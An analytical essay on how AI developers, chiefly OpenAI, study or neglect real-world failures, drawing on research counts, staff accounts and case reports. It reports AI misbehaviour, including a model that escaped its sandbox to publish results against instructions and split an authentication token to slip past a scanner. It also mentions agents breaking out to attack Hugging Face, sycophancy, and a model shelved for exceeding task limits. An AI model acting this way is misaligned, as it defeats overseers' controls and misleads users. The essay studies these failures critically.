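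Even a perfect count of research would not show that companies do less than society needs. Universities may neglect the same subjects for their own reasons, so a company could match their rate and still do too little.

### Incentives, data or taste

Strauss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gaps. Companies may avoid research that could hurt sales or help someone sue them. Outsiders may lack the data, because only the developer has full records of how people use its models. Or researchers may prefer other problems.

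If incentives were the only cause of gaps in research, universities would study the harms that companies avoid. If access to data were the only cause, companies would be ahead of universities on every subject, since academics rely on press reports and a few public collections of conversations. If researchers' preferences were the only cause, both groups might neglect the same subjects.

No single explanation fits all the counts. Companies lag behind universities in research on misinformation despite having better data, so a lack of data cannot be the reason. Incentives could explain both this lag and the companies' greater interest in accuracy. Companies and universities may both neglect effects on behaviour because they share the same research preferences, or because companies are reluctant to study these effects and universities are unable to. Paper counts alone cannot show which explanation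 is correct.

Strauss and colleagues blame researchers' preferences on a school of thought concerned with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They argue that it treats the model itself as the source of danger and so draws attention away from the products people use. They say this outlook shaped the companies' research and then spread to universities. They contrast OpenAI's early studies of misuse with its later focus on extreme risks and profitable products. This is their interpretation of the field's history, and the research counts do not test it. Practical pressures could also explain the preferences, because testing a model on a fixed set of questions is much quicker than following its users for months, and researchers need to publish.

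Companies differ widely in a newer count by the Future of Life Institute, which covers published technical research that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 for AI Lab Watch, his project to track developers' safety practices, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. Since 2023, Anthropic had published 46 such works, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. The institute found none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

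All these companies sell AI models, so market pressure alone can hardly explain why their research counts range from 46 to none. The priorities of leaders and researchers probably matter too. But market pressure also differs between companies, since a reputation for safety may be worth more to Anthropic than to a rival that competes on price.

The four American companies on the list have kept publishing research on extreme risks, with 22 pieces in 2023, 39 in 2024, 39 in 2025 and 23 in the first five months of 2026. The count leaves out papers on hallucinations and can't show how much research there is on misinformation or emotional dependence. The institute's mission is to reduce large-scale risks, so its choice of what to count reflects the same interests that Strauss and colleagues see in the field. There seems to be no newer count of research on everyday harms, and the balance may have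 changed since March 2025.

### What developers have measured in use

Developers also study their models in ways that a search for research papers can miss. In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses Claude, the company's own model, to summarise conversations and group similar ones. Staff can then see patterns of use, which can include uses no one thought to test, without reading individual chats. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not the businesses that build Claude into their products. Those products may lack the safeguards in Anthropic's app, so some of the failures most worth finding could occur there.

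Anthropic has also reported on deliberate misuse, describing in early 2025 how people used Claude to commit recruitment fraud, write malicious software, and run networks of fake social media accounts to influence politics. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regularly publishing such reports too. These reports show that developers watch for some harms to outsiders, which a purely selfish company might ignore. But they also present the company as the one that caught the criminal. Strauss and colleagues complain that developers' disclosures focus almost entirely on malicious users and ignore equivalent harm from ordinary commercial use.

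*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examined ordinary use of ChatGPT. The researchers used automated searches of conversations to look for signs of emotional attachment and collected over 4,000 survey responses from users. In a month-long trial, they also randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness and more dependence on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to spend, so heavy use may have made people lonely or lonely people may have used it more. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the results cannot show how they would have fared without it.

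In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to more than a million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method could alter the estimates considerably. The estimates also don't show how much of this distress, if any, ChatGPT caused.

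OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it also looks for unknown forms of misalignment in real-world use. A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend.

These studies are evidence against the strongest version of the under-investment claim, that companies avoid learning about everyday harms altogether. OpenAI published uncomfortable findings, including figures that a lawyer could quote in court. The studies also weaken the case that such research is impractical, since a month-long trial with 981 people is a modest project for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

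This research came late. ChatGPT had been public for more than two years when the study of emotional reliance appeared, and for almost three when OpenAI published its estimates of distress. By the time the estimates came out, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company. A lawsuit gives a developer a reason to measure a harm, but only after someone has suffered it. Research in one part of a company also does not necessarily change what another part checks before a release. The reliance study appeared about a month before the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but OpenAI still had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

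It is hard to know how representative the published studies are of developers' research. Developers can choose which results to release, and former staff have alleged that unfavourable research was withheld. Developers also do useful work that they never publish, since an engineer who finds a fault in the logs and fixes it has little reason to write a paper. The published record could therefore overstate or understate how much a company investigates real-world failures.

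### Staff, money and computing power

Figures on resources would avoid some of these problems, but developers release very few. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in teams devoted mainly to safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a team of more than ten people working on immediate product safety, such as filters and preventing users from getting around safeguards. The survey's examples of safety research included testing models for dangerous abilities and trying to understand their internal workings, but not studying their effects on users. Even complete answers might therefore have left out the researchers who study those effects.

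The institute's grades don't show how much a company studies everyday failures, because none of the index's 37 indicators measures this. In July 2026, the institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. For current harms, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D− and xAI an F. The panel based these grades on matters such as benchmark results, privacy, military use and how companies respond to incidents. A company could score well on a safety benchmark without knowing much about its users.

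Most of the sums companies disclose are for outside researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund that UK AISI created for independent alignment research. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 each in credit for using its models, and Anthropic usually gives about the same. The institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, but cites a third-party website for this.

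In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised a much larger sum, at least $1 billion to be invested within a year. One of its main areas is "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research, but the money also covers areas such as health. None of these figures shows what a developer spends on studying its own models, and grants to outsiders could grow while that spending shrank.

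Computing power is equally hard to trace. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, including how they divide computing power among their teams. A rough estimate would have been enough to earn the point, and the index's made-up example of a good answer has 15 percent going to safety. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, lists this division as "Not disclosed", along with the number of staff in each team and the cost of building the model.

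The average score on the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a change of method. Wan and colleagues had revised many of the questions, and they had to gather the information on six companies, including Anthropic, themselves, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the companies share little or no information about their models' impact on society.

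More disclosure would help, but a single figure for safety could combine work as different as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, testing whether it can help build a weapon, and studying whether it makes lonely people worse off. Only some of this work helps a company learn about real-world failures. Computing power is a particularly poor measure of research on users, since a survey needs hardly any. Anthropic pools its computing power, so it may not have a fixed share to report.

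An outsider judging whether a company learns too little would also need to know what it chose not to study. Suppose an employee proposes a two-month study of how a chatbot affects people with eating disorders, and a manager turns it down to keep a launch on schedule. The refusal would not appear in a count of papers, a safety index or a table of computing budgets, so outsiders would learn of it only from internal documents or from someone who was there. They also could not easily run the study themselves, because the company holds users' conversations with the chatbot.

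## What staff say about incentives inside the companies

The team that launches an AI model and the people who later deal with the damage may have different managers, budgets and targets. As a result, a company can skip a test that would have paid for itself. Economic models usually leave this out, because they treat a company as one decision-maker that weighs all its own gains and losses.

In the earlier invented example, where a release earned 15 and the model had a 10 percent chance of a defect, a test was worth 1.2 to the company. Now suppose the product team gets credit for the profit and pays 8 for any repair, while lawsuits and lost customers count against the legal department and next year's sales. The team expects 15 without a test and 15 − (0.1 × 8) = 14.2 with one. The test is therefore worth −0.8 to the team, which would turn it down even if it were free and took no time.

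A launch also has visible results. Usage may rise within days, and everyone knows which team was responsible. If a test leads to a repair, the harm never happens, so nobody can count it. If the test finds nothing, as it would nine times out of ten in the example, the only visible result is a delay. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*, a commentary on OpenAI, makes the same point about speed and averted disasters. Trout adds that the AI industry is prone to availability bias, the habit of judging a danger by how easily one can recall an example, and successful prevention leaves no examples to recall.

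Staff accounts and leaked documents give some idea of how strong these pressures are in practice. Most of them come from OpenAI.

### Product targets

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. Four employees with access to the company's internal Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the message (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history, and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

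The safer version was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. It flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users found it cold. By mid-October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems. Users could now choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. Gizmodo notes that this happened around the same time as the Code Orange, but the timing does not show that the usage target caused the change, and a usage target is not an instruction to skip safety tests.

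The target does, however, give staff a reason to worry about any safeguard that makes the product less appealing. A safeguard that drove away 1 percent of daily users would cancel about a fifth of the planned increase. The people it protected might be too few to affect the figure much. For instance, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and ChatGPT could fail all of them with little effect on the number of daily users.

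Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking usage was controversial when OpenAI began doing it in early 2023, because researchers cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure, and it helped the flattering GPT-4o update win approval despite testers' doubts. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks returning users because they show that ChatGPT is useful. The return rate does partly reflect usefulness, but it also counts people who come back because they have become dependent on the chatbot.

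### Launch dates and testing time

A fixed launch date can shorten testing even when nobody decides to test less. In a 2024 Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people said that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks before GPT-4o launched that May, to meet a date set by the company's leaders. The Post also reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and that the testers finished in a week. Fortune (2024) puts the time for safety testing at nine days.

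A representative of the preparedness team, which was responsible for these tests, agreed that the schedule was "squeezed" but said that a week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with senior managers that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The tests could still have changed the release. Even the employees who were dismayed by the rush had expected the model to pass. OpenAI denied cutting corners but promised to allow more time in future.

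In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing time at OpenAI had become very short. It spoke to eight people, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but days for o3. One tester called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said automation saved time.

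Automation helps most with fixed sets of questions, which a computer can run overnight. It helps less when experts have to explore a model for weaknesses that nobody anticipated. The Financial Times also raised a gap in fine-tuning tests, which automation would not explain. In these tests, testers train a copy of a model further on specialised data, such as biology data, to see what a determined expert might get it to do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. If so, the company did not know how much its newer models could help such an expert after this training.

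More direct evidence comes from DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times article. It reports that two employees e-mailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees say that the company added no security measures. Months after the e-mails, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, and he acknowledged that it needed to improve its security practices faster.

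The Times saw the e-mails, so this evidence does not depend only on people's memories. It is close to the best kind of evidence for the under-investment claim, because staff pointed out something the company was failing to observe and executives prioritized the release date. But nobody can be sure that better monitoring would have caught the agents in time, and the article does not give its cost.

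David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier models, resigned in the autumn of 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes his complaint, from an essay in the *Atlantic*, that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed and fought for change but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's account is weaker evidence of what OpenAI chose not to find out than the e-mails are, because he criticizes the company's culture and pace.

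How much a short test matters also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued in March 2025 that a new OpenAI statement on safety favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, shortening a test makes a release more likely, because testers have less time to find evidence of danger.

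### Computing power and staff

Safety researchers also compete with product teams for chips. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power to Superalignment, a team that studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" (quoted in Lawfare) and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team soon after he and Sutskever left.

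OpenAI's public promise makes Leike's complaint unusually easy to check for anyone with the company's records. But Superalignment worked on future systems, so its shortage of chips is weak evidence of how well OpenAI studied ChatGPT's failures. Established developers in general complain that they are short of computing power, according to Fortune (2026), so a study with no obvious effect on the next product is easy to postpone.

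Managers can redirect people as well as chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", called for a surge of work on ChatGPT, and told staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising. This shows how quickly a threat from rivals can change what employees work on. The delayed projects were commercial, so the report is not evidence that he took anyone away from safety work.

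Safety teams have also lost people who chose to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at all mental tasks) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by that August. Gizmodo lists several leaders who left over the following two years, including Andrea Vallone, who ran safety research related to mental health, and Heidecke. Any replacements OpenAI hires may take time to learn which problems their predecessors were worried about.

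In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the story and a day later added OpenAI's denial. Both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which separate leaders handle subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these leaders all report to its head of safety, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together. This could matter for a failure that involves several subjects, but the reorganisation alone does not show that OpenAI is studying risks any less.

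### Research that could embarrass the company

In late 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish unwelcome findings by its own economists, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who went to work for METR. Capacity reports that he alleged in an internal e-mail that the company hesitated to publish studies that might make AI look bad. The e-mail would be evidence that he objected at the time, but not that he was right about the company's motives.

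Job losses also differ from most real-world failures, because a model that replaces a worker may be doing what its developer intended. The same reluctance could still affect a study of flattery or emotional dependence.

The allegation is that OpenAI withheld research it had already done. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies test more when they are free to hide bad results, so secrecy could lead a company to learn more while the public learns less. But the model leaves out how researchers respond to secrecy. Economists who want to publish may leave a company that will not let them, and the company then loses the people who would have done its next study.

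OpenAI has kept publishing research on jobs. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18 percent of US jobs were at relatively higher risk of being eliminated in the near term. Morningstar reports that they thought many of even these jobs were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to disappear. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, OpenAI promises to share data about economic change widely. Because the study is fairly reassuring, its publication is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't suppress worrying findings. OpenAI's published estimates of how many users are in mental distress are better evidence of that.

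The Vanguard suggests that some safety research stays private because writing it up can seem like a distraction when everyone is rushing to release products. It reports the account of Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025. He said that many staff there work on practical dangers such as hate speech, biological weapons and self-harm, but that they publish little of this work and the company should publicise more of it.

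### The companies' case for speed

French-Owen's account shows that some former staff saw a good deal of safety work going on. Heidecke told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when he presented plans in June 2025 to protect vulnerable ChatGPT users, colleagues from other teams offered to help.

Safety staff can also stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. The decision came after months of incidents and public criticism, so it is hard to tell whether the same concerns would have stopped a launch a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that Altman has since agreed with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development. The two leaders' support suggests they doubt that the current pace leaves plenty of time for safety work, although each may also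 want his rivals to slow down.

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models early is that it learns from doing so. In this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued similarly in 2023 that a company cannot perfect a product in a laboratory. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him critically. If Mehdi is right, a long delay before release could leave a company knowing less about real-world failures.

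OpenAI's early experience gives this argument some support, because use of its model revealed a danger that one employee could then investigate with few resources. In 2020 OpenAI supplied a language model to Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots. This prompted Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, to test how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about whether Replika should be allowed to use the technology, and the two companies eventually stopped working together.

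A company learns from a release only if someone keeps looking for problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, when Altman began to receive strange e-mails from users who thought the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had, the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress in conversations. Krueger said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". For this failure at least, OpenAI had an early warning and the data it needed, but took years to look.

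### How far the testimony can be trusted

People who resign in protest are more likely to speak to reporters than people who are content, and reporters are more likely to quote them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* describes a *New Yorker* profile in which Altman explained the departures by saying that his "vibes" did not fit with much traditional AI safety work. Some researchers may therefore have left over a disagreement about which dangers matter. That would not show that OpenAI neglected the dangers its remaining staff cared about.

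Many witnesses are also anonymous, which makes it hard to check what they were in a position to know, but they have reasons to withhold their names. In 2024 current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements that stopped them from warning the public about risks. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, in a dispute over sensitive information, say their dismissals have frightened former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If they are right, the record is missing accounts from frightened employees as well as contented ones.

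Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. This is much broader evidence than a single resignation letter, but the journalists chose whom to approach and what to quote. The New York Times, which first published both their article and the report on the 2026 e-mails, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. An anonymous survey that asked everyone in a company's safety teams the same questions would give a better idea of how often deadlines cut studies short.

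Some of the criticism comes from people who never worked at OpenAI. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, told the Times that his team had reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The report sat in OpenAI's official system until he contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, who responded quickly. Researchers at the security company Hacktron said that OpenAI at first objected to how they had found a way into its systems, but later apologised and paid them $6,500. Both groups wanted recognition, but neither had a former employee's grievances. Their experience supports the employees' complaint that OpenAI could be slow to act on bad news, even when the news cost the company almost nothing to obtain.

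There is much less testimony about other developers. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) on the commentary site Intelligibberish. He gave no specific incidents, so his letter cannot show whether the pressure affected any test or study. Kokotajlo told the Times that other companies were not much better than OpenAI, but his own experience was at OpenAI. The lack of similar accounts from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI could mean that their staff are under less pressure, face stricter secrecy or get less press attention.

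## Case reports: when warnings did and did not stop a release

Three cases at OpenAI make complaints about pressure easier to judge, because readers can at least partly trace a particular warning to the decision that followed. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. In 2026 it paused its staff's use of one model and cancelled the release of another.

Before a harmful release, a company may have made any of three mistakes:

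- *Not looking.* Nobody at the company searches for the failure.
- *Looking but not measuring.* Staff know or suspect that the failure exists, but they have no test to show how common or serious it is.
- *Measuring but not acting.* Staff have the test results, and the company releases the model anyway.

A developer under-invests in understanding failures when it doesn't look for them or doesn't measure them. o3's hallucinations are not an example of this, because OpenAI had measured them before it released the model.

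### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe for improving science, coding or vaguer qualities such as intuition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. A version that staff came to call HH did best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

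HH combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means that an answer went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

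An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the honest answer gets (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.74 and the flattering one gets 0.66, so training favours the honest answer. If the ratings make up two fifths, the totals are 0.68 and 0.72, and training favours the flattering one. Two changes that each make users' ratings another fifth of the total reward would therefore both pass if engineers tested them separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

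HH did well on the fixed sets of questions too. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried the model by hand and had doubts. A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off, was too eager to keep a conversation going, and praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had no launch test that could check this impression, and its research on emotional reliance and mirroring (a chatbot's habit of echoing the user) did not yet inform launch decisions.

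Good scores and satisfied users thus favored a launch, while a few experts' impressions weighed against it. OpenAI chose to launch, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing it the next day.

Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the updated model fuelled anger, urged people to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

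OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Altman had just written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG again became the default version for hundreds of millions of people. GPT-4o remained the default model until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August.

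### Where the two accounts differ

The company and the journalists disagree most about how clearly the testers had identified the fault. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and the article places this before the decision to launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team warned against the release, but the original article does not.

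Both accounts could be literally true, because colleagues can discuss a fault in a chat channel without entering it in the formal record of a test. But the difference affects how much blame the managers deserve. A vague sense that something was off would have given them little to investigate. If the testers had already named the fault, someone could have spent a few days writing questions that invite flattery and comparing HH's answers with GG's. The dated messages in the Slack channel would show which account is closer to the truth.

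The accounts also give different causes. In its early assessment, published four days after the rollback began, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. The later article names one cause, the weight that training gave to exchanges users had liked. A smaller discrepancy concerns publicity. OpenAI says it did not proactively announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, but Altman announced it on X that Friday and said it had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

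### Which mistake OpenAI made

The launch of HH was mainly a failure to measure sycophancy. OpenAI's staff knew about the problem. A researcher had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Testing for it was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had built a test in 2022. OpenAI had not finished its own tests when it launched HH.

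This is fairly strong evidence for the under-investment claim, because OpenAI had failed to measure a known fault that a competitor had found a way to measure three years earlier. It also suggests that OpenAI neglected its own interest as well as society's, since a test that prevented a public rollback would probably have been worth running even for a company that cared only about its reputation.

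It is less certain that a test would have stopped the launch. A score only blocks a release if someone has decided what score is too high, and OpenAI was willing to go back to GG even though it knew GG flattered people. HH might have seemed only modestly more flattering than GG, with improvements elsewhere that made up for it.

OpenAI's return to GG is closer to measuring a problem but not acting on it. Altman had publicly admitted the fault, but OpenAI judged that GG's technical gains mattered more. Without a finished test, however, the company may not have known how much or how often GG flattered people, so a failure to measure probably contributed too. OpenAI also failed to look for some harms. Its investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so they could not see how often GG made things worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who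 had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The article does not tie each case to a version of ChatGPT, and some of these people might have had a crisis without a chatbot.

With hindsight, OpenAI says that launching HH was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. But nobody outside the company knows how often the same testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose they had doubts about 8 out of 20 updates, including the only 2 with a serious fault. An update they doubted would then have a one in four chance of a serious fault, which would justify some extra testing but perhaps not a cancellation. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since the model's launch, so even its managers had little experience for judging how far to trust the testers' doubts.

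OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it. It could also have delayed the launch by a week to test for what the experts had noticed. If the managers never considered this, their decision is harder to defend, because a short delay would have been reasonable even in response to a weak warning.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made six promises after the rollback. It would let bad behaviour block a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec. It would also sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch, and it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

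The last promise, to give users a plain account of limitations, is the easiest to check. In October 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a set of safety pages for a routine update to two of its models. They cover mental health, hallucinations, deceptive behaviour and other subjects. OpenAI had admitted that its 2025 release notes for the GPT-4o update did not say enough about what the update contained. Pages of test results are not quite the plain account it promised, but they are a clear improvement on those notes.

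OpenAI's tests of behaviour have also expanded. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model deceives users about its coding work, how it handles cases users flagged as hallucinations, and how it responds to simulated users in mental health conversations. None of the headings in its chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it under another heading or without publishing the result, so this is not evidence that the company dropped the test it promised.

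It is harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI uses the alpha phase, or whether it now trusts its expert testers more. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that bad behaviour can now block a launch, but OpenAI had test scores to support that decision. Its harder promise was to block a launch on an expert's impression even when the scores look good, as they did for HH. The company might keep that promise without leaving any public evidence.

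### A model that kept trying

The second case concerns internal use rather than a release. In 2026 a small number of OpenAI's staff had access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes failures that the company's tests had missed.

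In one case, staff entered the model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the challenge's own instructions, which are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment designed to block access to the outside world. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its method.

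In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner stopped it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. It wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable by itself.

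OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a person has looked at it. Staff then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, though OpenAI gave no figures. Its own staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out first. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

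Before staff began using the model, OpenAI's safety tests suited models that work for shorter periods, so they did not measure how this one behaved over longer periods. Once staff were using it, the company monitored it carefully, measured what it found and acted. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited, monitored use is the best way to find the rest. This case only partly supports that view. The model escaped its sandbox in an hour, so a safety test that ran for an afternoon might have caught the same behaviour. An escape was also foreseeable, since the purpose of a sandbox is to prevent one.

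OpenAI lost relatively little by acting on this warning, since the pause disappointed no customers and postponed no launch. The company had also suffered some of the harm itself, because other entrants had seen the method by the time it withdrew the GitHub submission. Six later records in the challenge credit the method, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company had entered, used it too. Economic theory predicts that a company will deal quickly with a failure that gives its research away to rivals. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month that the company published this account, so the new safeguards did not solve the wider problem.

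### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its tool for programmers, but on 28 September it said that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

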